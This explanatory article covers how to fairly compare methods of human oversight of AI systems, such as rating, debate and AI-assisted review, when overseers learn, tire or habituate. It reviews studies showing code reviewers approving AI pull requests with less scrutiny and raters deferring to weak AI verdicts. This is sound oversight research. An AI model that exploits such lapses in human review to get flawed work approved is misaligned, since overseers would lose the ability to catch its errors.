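# How to compare AI oversight methods fairly when the human overseers learn

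## What an oversight comparison measures and how practice can distort it

An oversight method is a procedure, including any aids, that people use to judge, correct or train an AI system. The person judging is the overseer, the AI system is the agent, and each item the overseer looks at (an answer, a code change, a clip of a simulated robot) is a case. Developers depend on these methods because nobody can write a formula for much of what they want from an AI system, so they have to train it on human judgments. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

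Unaided human judgment becomes less reliable as AI agents overtake their overseers at particular tasks. The field of scalable oversight looks for replacements. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably even after they start to reach broadly human-level performance. The natural way to test whether a proposed method beats the one people already use is to have people try both, but they learn as they do so, which can distort the comparison.

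### Four methods, and what a study can score

The simplest method is rating, in which the overseer sees one output and gives it a score. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale of 1 to 10. In a comparison, the overseer sees two outputs and picks the better one or calls a tie. Developers favour comparisons because they assume people find it easier to pick the better of two outputs than to score either one. A demonstration is more work for the overseer, who performs the task so that the agent can imitate it.

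The fourth method is assisted review, in which the overseer makes the judgment with help from another AI system. The helper may be a critic that points out flaws in the output. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the overseer decides between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran debates on scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, giving each side three turns of at most 100 words.

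The most obvious measure is accuracy, the share of cases the overseer gets right. Measuring it requires a trusted answer for every case. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models, and scored their answers against labels from high-quality human raters. On the sentences where an AI fact-checker was least confident, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time, while people who saw the AI's search results and selected evidence, but not its verdict, were right 73.3%.

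Even accuracy can be compared in two ways, by final score or by change from a starting score. Carro and colleagues asked each person for an answer before and after the debate, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In their baseline condition, where a single AI consultant argued for one answer, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. Debate was about 9 points ahead on final accuracy but about 19 points ahead on change in accuracy, because the debate group started about 10 points lower.

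Time matters too, since a slightly more accurate method may not be worth using if it takes twice as long. Researchers can count judgments per hour, or fix the time and count what people produce. They can also measure workload, the mental effort a method requires, or train an agent on the feedback and measure how well it performs. This last measure is almost unavoidable when overseers only give demonstrations, because they make no judgments that could be right or wrong.

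These measures can disagree. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested two interfaces with ten people who had experience of reinforcement learning and were teaching a simulated one-legged robot to hop. They spent 21 minutes with a standard interface that showed two clips at a time, and 21 minutes with a new one that let them explore and compare groups of clips. With the new interface they produced 86.7% more preferences and made slightly fewer mistakes (10.8% against 12.8%). The agents trained on those preferences earned an average reward of 1043, against 648 with the standard interface, but with only ten participants this difference was not statistically significant. The participants also rated the new interface as harder to use, and one of the most successful called it more cognitively demanding. Whether it is the better oversight method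 depends on which of these results matter most, and perhaps on how long people have to keep working.

### How overseers change during a study

A practice effect is a change in performance that comes from having done the task before, whichever oversight method is used. Someone checking facts learns which searches give useful results and what the rating categories mean. Practice can also change which method looks best. Jain and colleagues found that the evidence display no longer gave a detectable benefit once their pool of raters had become more skilled.

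Fatigue works in the other direction. It is a decline in performance or effort within a stretch of work, which rest can reverse. One symptom is what *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) calls autopilot, where a person applies the same label over and over without much thought. Three people labelled text in successive batches, and their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the late batches, with a clear trend in two of the three. Agreement between the labellers also fell most steeply in those batches. This suggests fatigue but isn't conclusive, because a person who has come to prefer one category will also produce longer runs of it, even when alert. A better test would be whether the runs shorten again after a break.

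That alternative explanation is an example of a threshold shift, a change in how readily an overseer flags or approves a case rather than in how well they can tell good cases from bad. A code reviewer who grows stricter over an afternoon will catch more of the faulty changes and reject more of the sound ones. Their accuracy may rise or fall depending on how many of the changes are faulty, even though their ability to spot faults has stayed the same. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a broader version of the problem, "annotator drift", among the common sources of error in preference data, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that labels shift with the rater's condition during the work, and that the distortion then survives into the trained model. Recruiting a more representative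 group of raters would not fix this, because the change happens within each rater and does not come from differences in their backgrounds.

Finally, overseers adapt to the agent. Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard exam questions with the help of an unreliable chat assistant. The participants learned to trust the assistant on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some began asking about each answer option separately, resetting the conversation in between, to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. Some of what the participants learned was specific to that assistant and would become harmful if it were replaced with a model that is good at arithmetic but unreliable on facts, a risk that ordinary practice at exam questions doesn't carry.

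All four changes can happen to the same person on the same day, and they can offset one another. If an overseer gains five points from practice and loses five to tiredness, their score will stay the same, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that nothing changed.

### Periods, sequences and the two basic designs

Medical statisticians have dealt with a version of this problem for decades, and their terms apply well here. A period is a part of a study in which a person uses one method. A sequence is the order in which a person uses the methods, so someone who uses A and then B follows the sequence AB.

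Carryover is any effect of the method used in one period on performance in a later period. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard medical case, in which a patient takes an active drug and then a placebo, and the placebo seems to work because some of the drug's effect persists. The equivalent in an oversight study is a reviewer who learns from an AI critic what to look for in a piece of code and keeps looking for it after the critic is removed.

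In a parallel-group design, each person uses only one of the compared methods. Carro and colleagues used this design, showing each participant a single debate so that one debate could not affect how they judged the next. Jain and colleagues split their raters into ten groups, one for each version of the assistance and one with none, and spread people who had taken part in an earlier round evenly across them. Otherwise, a group with more returning raters could have scored higher for reasons unrelated to its method, so using separate groups does not by itself remove the effects of practice.

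In a crossover design, each person uses two or more methods in an assigned sequence. Each participant serves as their own control, which removes a lot of noise because a careful person tends to be careful under both methods. According to clinical trial guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, this reduces the number of participants a trial needs, sometimes greatly. Researchers in human–computer interaction call the same two designs "between-subjects" and "within-subjects", and tend to use the second. *Some Whys and Hows of Experiments in Human–Computer Interaction* (Hornbæk, 2013) cites a sample of 73 studies in the field, of which 60% were within-subjects and 32% between-subjects.

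### A constructed example

Suppose methods A and B are equally good, and a newcomer judges 70% of cases correctly with either one. Suppose also that practice adds 6 percentage points in the second session, whichever method the person uses, and that nobody gets tired.

The researcher has everyone use A in the first session and B in the second, an order that seems natural because A is the familiar method. The average score is 70% for A and 76% for B, so the researcher wrongly concludes that B improves oversight by 6 points. Testing a thousand participants would produce the same wrong answer with a narrower margin of error.

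If half the participants instead use A first and the other half use B first, each method gets half its scores from newcomers, who average 70%, and half from practised people, who average 76%. Both methods then average 73%, and the difference disappears.

| Schedule | Average for A | Average for B | Apparent lead of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses A first | 70% | 76% | 6 points |
| Three quarters use A first | 71.5% | 74.5% | 3 points |
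| Half use A first | 73% | 73% | none |

In general, if a share *p* of the participants uses A first, B's apparent lead is 6 × (2*p* − 1) points. It vanishes only when *p* is one half, so the two groups should be the same size. Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *CONSORT 2010 statement*, a reporting guideline for crossover trials, likewise state that with equal numbers in each sequence, a change over time does not on average bias the comparison. It can still add to the statistical uncertainty, so a careful analysis accounts for it. The 73% average doesn't describe anyone in the example, since newcomers score 70% and practised people 76%. Balancing the order therefore recovers the difference between the methods, but not how well a given overseer would do with either.

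The 6-point practice effect assumed here would be larger than the 4-point gain that Jain and colleagues measured from showing people evidence. Hornbæk uses the same schedule, with the control interface first and the new one second, as an example of how a study can become invalid, because the experience participants gain may produce a difference unrelated to the new interface.

Some oversight studies use a fixed order, though practice does not always favour the method being tested. In the exam-question study, Bowman and colleagues had every participant finish 100 questions with the assistant before starting on a different 100 without it. Participants scored 75.4% with the assistant and 57.2% without. The researchers point out that any learning would have favoured the unassisted condition, which came second, and so would have narrowed the gap. That is a fair defence against practice effects,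 and a few points of learning would matter little in a gap of 18 points anyway. It does not fully address fatigue. Participants who were tired or bored by the second hundred questions would have done worse for a reason unrelated to the assistant's absence, which would have inflated the gap.

Swapping the order for half the participants is often an easy way to correct for practice, but it works only if practice helps both methods equally. MacKenzie warns in *Within-subjects vs. Between-subjects Designs* that experience with one condition sometimes helps or harms performance in the next by a different amount depending on which came first. Suppose newcomers score 70% with either method, but using A first adds 6 points to a person's later score with B, while using B first adds only 2 points to a later score with A. Average scores in a perfectly balanced study would then be 71% for A and 73% for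 B.

Anyone planning a comparison should therefore start by finding out how much overseers are likely to change during the study. They should then decide which effect to measure and at what level of overseer experience, because these choices determine what training, time limits and baseline are fair. They can then choose between separate groups for each method and a crossover, in which the same people use every method. A crossover needs a balanced schedule and a careful check on whether using one method will change performance under the next. The analysis has to account for practice, fatigue and changing standards. If the agent is also learning from its overseers, the planner has to decide which version of the agent each overseer will face.

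## How much overseers change with experience

The constructed example assumed a practice effect of 6 points. Recent studies of people judging AI output report changes about that large or larger, and many of the differences between oversight methods that researchers hope to detect are no bigger. The changes are not all in the same direction, and only one of the studies below randomly chose which people got a better chance to learn.

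### Fact-checkers over three waves

Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking study at Google DeepMind in three waves. All the raters came from one pool on Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants, and all the sentences came from the same set of 1,918. The accuracy of raters working without AI help rose 7.6 points, from 75.1% in the first wave (475 people) to 82.7% in the third.

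The 4-point gain from the evidence display, described earlier, comes from the second wave, which compared nine kinds of AI assistance with none. It applies to 280 hard cases, on which the AI fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time. By the third wave, unassisted accuracy on these cases had risen from 69.3% to 74.1%, and the gain had disappeared. A fuller display, which added the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, significantly reduced accuracy to 70.0% (in the statistical sense). In the second wave, accuracy with that display had been slightly above the baseline.

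An AI's verdict can become more harmful as raters improve, even if they trust it no more than before. Suppose raters adopt the verdict on a random 30% of the hard cases. This lowers their accuracy by 2.6 points if they would otherwise have been right 69.3% of the time, and by 4.1 points if they would have been right 74.1% of the time. The second figure happens to equal the loss in the third wave. In the second wave, the evidence in the full display may have made up for the accuracy lost by deferring to a weak adviser.

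Practice may well have made the raters better and the assistance less useful, but the design can't establish this because Jain and colleagues did not randomly assign people to more or less practice. They opened the third wave to everyone in the pool, so the comparison is between two overlapping groups at two different times.

Average accuracy could rise between waves without anyone learning if better fact-checkers are more likely to come back. Suppose half the first-wave raters were right 67.5% of the time and the other half 82.7%, for an average of 75.1%. If only the better half had returned, accuracy in the third wave would have been 82.7%. Such an extreme case is unlikely, since the third wave had about as many raters per experiment as the first (471 on average), but a milder version could explain part of the rise.

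Jain and colleagues mention that the rater pool had also done factuality tasks for other teams, so nobody can convert the 7.6 points into a gain per hour of this task. Raters also did their own research online, and their search tools may have improved between waves. Memory of particular sentences is a weaker explanation. Someone who rated 42 of the 1,918 sentences in the first wave and a random 28 in the third would, on average, see fewer than one sentence twice.

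Motivation could produce a similar pattern. Around the time of the second wave, the researchers offered separate groups of raters a bonus worth an hour's pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Among these raters, accuracy was 72.4% with the evidence display and 68.9% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Perhaps people who try harder benefit less from assistance, even without extra practice.

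In the third wave, people could take part in more than one experiment, so some of the "unassisted" raters had probably used the AI's evidence in an earlier session and learned from it where to look. If so, that earlier assistance helped raise the unassisted baseline that assisted raters later failed to beat.

A benefit can also be significant in one wave and not in the next without having changed. In the second wave, the evidence display raised the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) by 0.308, with a standard error of 0.136. A third-wave estimate was 0.084, with a standard error of 0.183. The difference is 0.22, with a standard error of about 0.23, so the data are compatible with no change in the benefit. This check is rough because the two estimates come from different statistical models and slightly different sets of cases. The reversal for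 the full display is stronger evidence of a change.

Even if each rater did change, they may not have become more skilled. Suppose 80% of the sentences are true, and a rater correctly passes 75% of the true ones and catches 75% of the false ones, for an accuracy of 75%. If they become more lenient, so that they pass 90% of the true sentences and catch only 53% of the false ones, their accuracy rises to about 82.5%. On the standard model of such judgments, their ability to tell true from false hasn't improved. Raters could also have scored higher by no longer choosing "Can't confidently assess", which Jain and colleagues counted as a wrong answer. Separate error rates for true and false sentences would help distinguish these changes from a gain in skill. A later section covers the statistics.

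Practice is still the most natural explanation for much of the rise. But 7.6 points is better read as how far a pool of raters can move between rounds than as what practice does to a person. Whatever the cause, researchers can't reuse an old baseline. Jain and colleagues collected a new one in each wave, and this is how they discovered the harm from the full display. Had they compared its 70.0% with the second-wave baseline of 69.3%, it would have looked harmless. (Their paper gives that baseline as 67.3% in an appendix, which would have made the display look even better.)

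### Reviewers of AI-written code

Code review, unlike fact-checking, often has no right answer, at least at the time, so researchers tend to measure how often reviewers approve. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, which a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back for changes. The data covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

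Yu and colleagues ordered the reviews by each person's experience and divided them into ten equal groups, or deciles. Approval rose 14.5 points, from 27.9% in the first decile to 42.4% in the tenth. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviewing, it rose only 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Most of this discrepancy arises because the first comparison uses the two ends of the range and the second uses the two halves. When the deciles are also split in half, the first five average 29.3% and the last five 36.7%, close to the second result. The change varied among reviewers, with 52% becoming more approving and 28% becoming less so.

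Comparing people with their own earlier behaviour deals with most of the turnover problem, though it leaves out anyone who stopped before their tenth review. To separate experience from calendar time, the researchers fitted a model for each reviewer that included both. This is possible because people review in bursts, so their tenth and twentieth reviews may be a day or two months apart. Approval tended to rise with experience for 65% of reviewers, but with calendar time for only 46%, about what chance would produce.

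Case difficulty is harder to account for. The median pull request did not get smaller, but size is a crude measure of difficulty, since a serious fault can be hard to spot even in a short change. Yu and colleagues also looked at human-written code in the same projects. Its approval rate fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while the rate for AI code rose from 30.7% to 41.7% by July. This is good evidence that reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about all code.

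A rise in approval of AI code but not of human code is not evidence against the most obvious rival explanation, that the AI code got better, because better AI code would produce the same pattern. The developers of all four main agents updated them during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

They nevertheless favour habituation, meaning that reviewers inspect less carefully after a run of good experiences. Their main evidence is that inline comments fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and fell most among the reviewers whose approval rose most. They argue that if reviewers had only become more trusting for good reasons, they would approve more but inspect just as closely. This inference is weak because the number of comments depends on the faults in the code as well as the reviewer's effort. A careful reviewer would leave fewer comments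 on cleaner code, and approving a change usually takes less explanation than sending it back.

Workload is another possible explanation. The median wait between a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that produced code faster than people could review it, and the share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. But AI-written pull requests there received about 9% more human comments after the company began pushing for faster output, so a heavy workload doesn't always lead to fewer comments on AI code.

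Other evidence is similarly mixed. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 62.5% of respondents described adopting deeper checks because AI code can look clean and still be wrong, though people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, give it more autonomy than new users do. That trend is also hard to interpret, because the product was improving while its users gained experience.

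*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up on the same 400 reviewers, tested whether changes in the wording of reviews predict later changes in approval or the reverse. Approval mostly changed first. That fits a threshold shift, in which reviewers become readier to approve before they start to write differently, but it also fits a sensible response to better code. Testing reviewers on code changes with known faults would distinguish these explanations, because better code couldn't explain why experienced reviewers let more of those faulty changes through.

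### Voters judging unchanged models

Freezing the AI system removes this ambiguity. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) did this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using votes from Chatbot Arena. Visitors to this public website write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu kept only votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed, which left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

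For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, where the average share was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs were compared often in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Some of this could have come from new visitors who were harder to please. So Chen and colleagues compared voters with themselves, using 24,508 identifiers that appeared over at least a month, and found a rise of 1.90 points a month. When they compared the same voter on the same pair, the rise was 2.30 points, with a much wider margin of error. The identifiers come from network addresses, so some may represent several people in one office or household.

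Experience on the site explains part of the trend. Within the same calendar month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers. But the rejection rate still rose by 1.50 points a month with the number of earlier votes held constant. Newcomers' first recorded votes also became 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" with each later month of arrival, and they can't have learned this by voting on the site. Chen and colleagues suggest that people had become used to better AI in general and judged the old models against it.

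Visitors wrote their own prompts, so harder questions might explain the trend instead. The log contains no text, but it records each prompt's language and several tags for its difficulty. Controlling for these reduced the rise only to 1.63 points a month, and among easy English prompts it was 1.30. The rise also remained after controlling for changes to the website, with estimates between 1.03 and 2.61 points depending on how finely the researchers divided the period.

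Voters who picked a winner in 2024 still chose the stronger model about 66.5% of the time, with no trend. This looks like a threshold shift, with voters about as able to tell the better answer from the worse one but demanding more of both. Chen and colleagues point out that it could also be closer scrutiny, because a voter who notices more flaws in both answers will reject more pairs without changing the ranking. Their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

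The drift was similar across models, so the researchers could remove it. They estimated each month's change from other models' pairs and subtracted it, and the average trend for a model fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Someone running a long oversight study could make a similar correction by mixing a fixed set of old cases into every period. The votes end in August 2024, and standards may not have kept rising at the same speed since then.

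### Why one group grew more approving and the other harsher

The code reviewers and the Arena voters seem to have moved in opposite directions, but the same process could explain both trends. Overseers approve something when they think its quality exceeds their standards. Approval can therefore rise while standards rise, as long as perceived quality rises faster.

Across all Arena votes, including those on new models, the share of "both are bad" barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Yet the models had improved so much that one drawn from the last month would be expected to score about 78% against one from the first. Voters' standards had risen about as fast as the models improved. If coding agents improved a little faster than reviewers' standards rose, approval of their code would go up even though the reviewers had become stricter. The falling approval of human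 code in the same projects is consistent with this, although the mix of human contributions may also have changed.

The two jobs also create different incentives. A visitor to Arena can reject both answers with one click and move on, while a code reviewer who rejects a change usually has to explain why, wait for a new version and review that too, perhaps with a dozen other changes in the queue. Doing this repeatedly might lower a reviewer's standards in a way that casual voting would not. The available data can't show how much of the difference comes from incentives and how much from the code getting better.

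Approval rates moved by several points in both cases without clear evidence of any change in skill. When comparing oversight methods, this matters more than the direction of the drift. If a study tests one method in the spring and another in the autumn, and scores them by how many faults people flag, such drift could easily determine which method scores higher.

### Learning to tell cases apart

The clearest gain in skill comes from an experiment on spotting AI-written text. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) asked 254 Czech speakers to tell apart pairs of short passages, one by a human and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o. It randomly assigned people to learn the answer after each pair or to get their results only at the end. The group with immediate feedback was right 65.1% of the time, and the other group 55.4%.

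Only the group that received feedback improved with practice. Each further pair multiplied its odds of a correct answer by about 1.05, so the odds were roughly 2.5 times as high on the twentieth pair as on the first. The group without feedback showed no significant trend, and the people in it who felt most certain made the most mistakes. A threshold shift is unlikely to explain the improvement, because every pair contained exactly one AI text and participants couldn't raise their scores by becoming more suspicious. However, the feedback group may have learned to recognize one model's style, and might do worse with a different model.

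These results also bear on the fact-checkers, because Jain and colleagues describe immediate feedback only for their tutorial quiz, and repetition without feedback did not help Milička's participants. But looking up claims online provides a kind of feedback, so the two tasks aren't strictly comparable. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) likewise found no change within a session when judges had to pick the human-written document from a pair. They chose one of the two types in 45.87% of the first third of their judgments, 45.74% of the second and 46.03% of the last.

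Some other reports of learning are much less convincing. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Eroding the Truth-Default*, had 154 people rate news items on a scale from human-written to machine-written, and concluded that participants got better at detecting AI text with exposure. The evidence is that average ratings drifted towards "human" early in the session. This is a change in how people used the scale, and it doesn't show whether they were right. If most of the items were machine-written, the drift would mean participants were getting worse.

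Two later analyses from the same project do report accuracy. In the first, *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items and declined after about 30, as people increasingly answered "fake". But about 98% of the texts were machine-written, so people who generally suspected machine authorship could score well without being able to recognize it. The paper's sample sizes are also inconsistent. It reports 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, but its reported median of 12 judgments per person would require more than 6,000.

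In the second, *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), people's accuracy at spotting AI text stayed around 56%, while their accuracy at spotting fake news fell from 71.2% over the first ten items to 60.9% over items 21 to 30. The researchers attribute this fall to fatigue. But the 504 participants made 2,438 judgments, fewer than five each on average, so those who reached item 21 were a small and unusual group. They may have been worse at spotting fake news from the start.

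Milička's participants improved within a single sitting. There is less evidence on how professional reviewers change over months, but *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) provides some from Meta. Human reviewers and an AI judge separately assessed conversations between customers and business chatbots, and auditors checked both. Luo and Gao scored the reviewers and the judge by net detection rate, the share of real faults flagged minus the share of non-faults flagged by mistake. A reviewer who flags everything scores zero (100% minus 100%), so this score is harder to inflate by flagging more readily than the share of faults caught is.

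Over four and a half months, the human reviewers' score rose by between 0.11 and 0.16 on each of the four things they assessed, such as whether the chatbot had failed at something it should have been able to do. The AI judge improved as well. The reviewers' higher scores suggest that, at least as a workforce, they got better at telling good conversations from bad. They don't show that individuals learned from experience or from working alongside the AI, because during the same months Meta revised its guidelines, trained the reviewers, and reassigned reviewers more than 70 times based on regular testing. Moving weaker reviewers to other work would raise the average even if nobody improved.

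The gains also stopped, with the human scores moving by no more than 0.05 over the next ten weeks. After that, the reviewers' labels always agreed with the auditors', and Luo and Gao treat the human score from then on as impossible to measure rather than perfect.

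## Deciding which effect to measure

Researchers can't say which oversight method is better without specifying how experienced the overseers are. Jain and colleagues tested an evidence display that helped one wave of raters but made no detectable difference to a later one, and both results may be right. Researchers therefore need to define their estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate, including for whom and after how much experience.

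An overseer's experience can mean how many cases they have judged, or how many they have judged with a particular aid. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) define four effects that separate the two. They write mainly about doctors who receive software recommendations, but their definitions apply to any oversight method that adds an aid to a person's own judgment. To compare two methods A and B, a researcher can read "unaided" as "using A" and "aided" as "using B".

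### Four histories and four effects

In an invented example, 80% of overseers who have never had the aid judge their 200th case correctly. The figure is 81% for those who get the aid for the first time on that case, 79% for those who have had it on every case, and 77% for those who had it for the first 199 cases and then lost it.

*Y*(history) is the average accuracy that the whole group of overseers would reach at case *t* with a given history. Each of the four effects is a difference between two such averages.

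| Effect at case *t* | What it compares | Formula | At case 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use of the aid against no use | *Y*(first use) − *Y*(never) | 81 − 80 = +1 |
| Habituation | Constant use against first use | *Y*(always) − *Y*(first use) | 79 − 81 = −2 |
| Global | Constant use against no use | *Y*(always) − *Y*(never) | 79 − 80 = −1 |
| Skilling | Aid just withdrawn against no use | *Y*(withdrawn) − *Y*(never) | 77 − 80 = −3 |

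The global effect equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, because the first-use score cancels out. In the example, +1 and −2 add up to −1. If the immediate and habituation effects have the same sign, the global effect must also have that sign.

Opposite signs are more informative. A negative immediate effect with positive habituation means that the aid hinders people at first, but they learn to use it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic training before people use such an aid on real cases, or an interface that is easier to learn. A positive immediate effect with negative habituation, as in the example, means that the aid helps people at first but helps less as they use it. They may have started accepting its verdicts without checking, or they may have become annoyed by its mistakes and started ignoring it. These problems need opposite remedies, and the signs alone don't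 show which one is present.

Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews to find out whether overseers are accepting everything the aid says or ignoring it. Splitting the cases by whether the aid was right would also help, since overseers who accept everything will do worse when the aid was wrong, and those who ignore it will lose its benefit when it was right.

Now suppose that on the very first case, newcomers score 70% without the aid and 76% with it. The global effect is then +6 at case 1 and −1 at case 200, a fall of 7 points. It would be natural to blame all of this on habituation, but habituation accounts for only 2 points. The other 5 come from the drop in the immediate effect from +6 to +1, which happened because unaided people improved with practice and had less need of help. In symbols, with τ for the global effect, δ for the immediate effect and Δ for habituation:

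τ(*t*) − τ(1) = [δ(*t*) − δ(1)] + Δ(*t*)

A better interface might recover the 2 points. It would probably do little about the 5 points, since there is nothing wrong with people learning to do the job themselves. In a real study, the immediate effect could also change because later cases were harder or working conditions had changed, so researchers should keep the mix of cases the same throughout.

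### Matching the effect to the decision

Different employers could look at these numbers and reasonably make different choices.

| Decision | Relevant comparison | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to give the aid to one-off raters who judge a few cases each | Immediate effect at case 1 | +6 |
| Whether to lend it to experienced, unaided reviewers for one short job | Immediate effect at case 200 | +1 |
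| Whether a permanent team should always work with it | Global effect at a late case | −1 |
| Whether people trained with it can cover for an outage | Skilling effect | −3 |
| Whether to switch it off today for a team that is used to it | Constant use against withdrawal | +2 for keeping it |

The last comparison, which is not among Wang and Baiocchi's four, is the one managers are most likely to make by accident. Suppose a manager switches off the aid for a morning to see whether the team still needs it. Accuracy falls from 79% to 77%, so the aid appears to be worth 2 points, but the team would have scored 80% if it had never used the aid. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, calls this 2-point drop the tool-removal cost and warns that, despite its name, it measures only what the tool currently contributes and doesn't show dependence or lost skill.

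The tool-removal cost and the skilling effect also add up to the global effect (+2 − 3 = −1). Whether the manager should switch the aid off for good depends on how quickly the team would make up the missing 3 points. None of these numbers measure that speed, because the skilling effect describes only the first case after withdrawal.

The length of the job also matters. Suppose the global effect declines steadily from +6 at case 1 to −1 at case 200. It averages +2.5 over those cases, so a company whose raters leave after 200 cases should provide the aid, even though it does slight harm towards the end. If the effect then remains at −1, a company whose reviewers stay for thousands of cases should not provide it. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2025), in *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies*, call the average over a period the time-averaged effect and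 the effect at a single point in that period the point effect. Researchers have to say which one they mean and which cases it covers.

None of the four effects exactly fits the common case of a company that wants to give reviewers with years of unaided experience a permanent AI critic. The immediate effect covers only their first use of the critic, while the global effect describes people who had it from the start and may never have learned to work alone. To find out how experienced reviewers do after a few hundred aided cases, the study has to introduce the critic late for some people and keep following them.

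### Lost skill or missed practice

A negative skilling effect can occur without any loss of ability. In the example, people whose aid has just been removed score 77%, which is 3 points below people who never had it but 7 points above the newcomers' 70%. They have improved, but less than people who did all the work themselves. Wang and Baiocchi are therefore too quick to treat a negative effect as a sign of deskilling, a loss of ability caused by relying on the aid.

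Trattner makes the same distinction and recommends two comparison groups, one that practises the task without AI and another that spends the time on something unrelated. In Trattner's invented example, people score 70% on a later unaided test after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it, and 60% after no further practice. The AI group has learned as much as it would have from ordinary practice, but a study without the no-practice group could easily report that the tool "taught them nothing". To show that ability has fallen, a study would also need an unaided score from before the aid was introduced, on cases of known and equal difficulty.

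The best direct evidence comes from Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In their second experiment, they randomly assigned 667 people to solve fraction problems with or without an AI assistant. After an easy pretest, the AI group had the assistant for 11 problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. Among the 585 people who passed an attention check and solved at least one pretest problem, the AI group got 71% of those last three problems right and the unaided group got 77%. This is a skilling effect of −6 percentage points after about 15 minutes.

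The effect looked much larger in Liu and colleagues' first experiment, at 57% against 74%. But that experiment excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and weak participants in the AI group could pass that test by having the assistant answer for them. The second experiment fixed this by screening participants with the pretest instead. It also gave the unaided group a sidebar of worked solutions and removed it when the AI group lost the assistant, so that both groups saw their screen change.

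It is unclear how far the result extends to oversight. The assistant had the correct solution to every problem, and 61% of its users said they had mainly asked for answers. Those users scored 65% on the test, while those who said they had asked for hints scored 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference in scores may have other causes, but it suggests that overseers may learn less from an aid that gives verdicts than from one that points to evidence.

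Studies without a never-aided group can't measure a skilling effect. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged over a month whether news items were real, with an AI chatbot available for part of each session. Accuracy rose by 21% while people used the chatbot. On new items that they judged alone straight afterwards, accuracy was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. The chatbot could have caused this drop, but so could boredom or a harder set of items in the last week. Accuracy at the beginning of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot, showed no significant change, which is a reason to doubt any lasting loss of skill.

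Medicine has a similar problem. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. In that study, 19 experienced doctors in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomized, so a change in patients or season could explain some of the drop.

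The timing of the unaided test matters too. Someone who has just lost a helpful tool may be irritated or unwilling to try, and this may pass by the next day. Liu and colleagues found some sign of this in their first experiment, where the AI group skipped 20% of the test problems and the other group skipped 11%. In their second experiment, the figures were 10% and 7%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Trattner suggests testing people on new material after a delay of perhaps 7 to 14 days. An immediate test is right for a company worried about an outage, while a delayed one is better for measuring what people have learned.

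### The stepped double wedge design

Each overseer has only one history, so measuring the four effects requires randomly assigning people to different histories. Basse, Ding and Toulis (2019), in *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation*, worked out how to do this for the immediate and habituation effects. One of their motivating examples was a programme that mailed households reports on their energy use. The first report reduced consumption, but the effect was much smaller after a few more reports. In their wedge design, some units always get the treatment, some never do, and the rest start it at different times.

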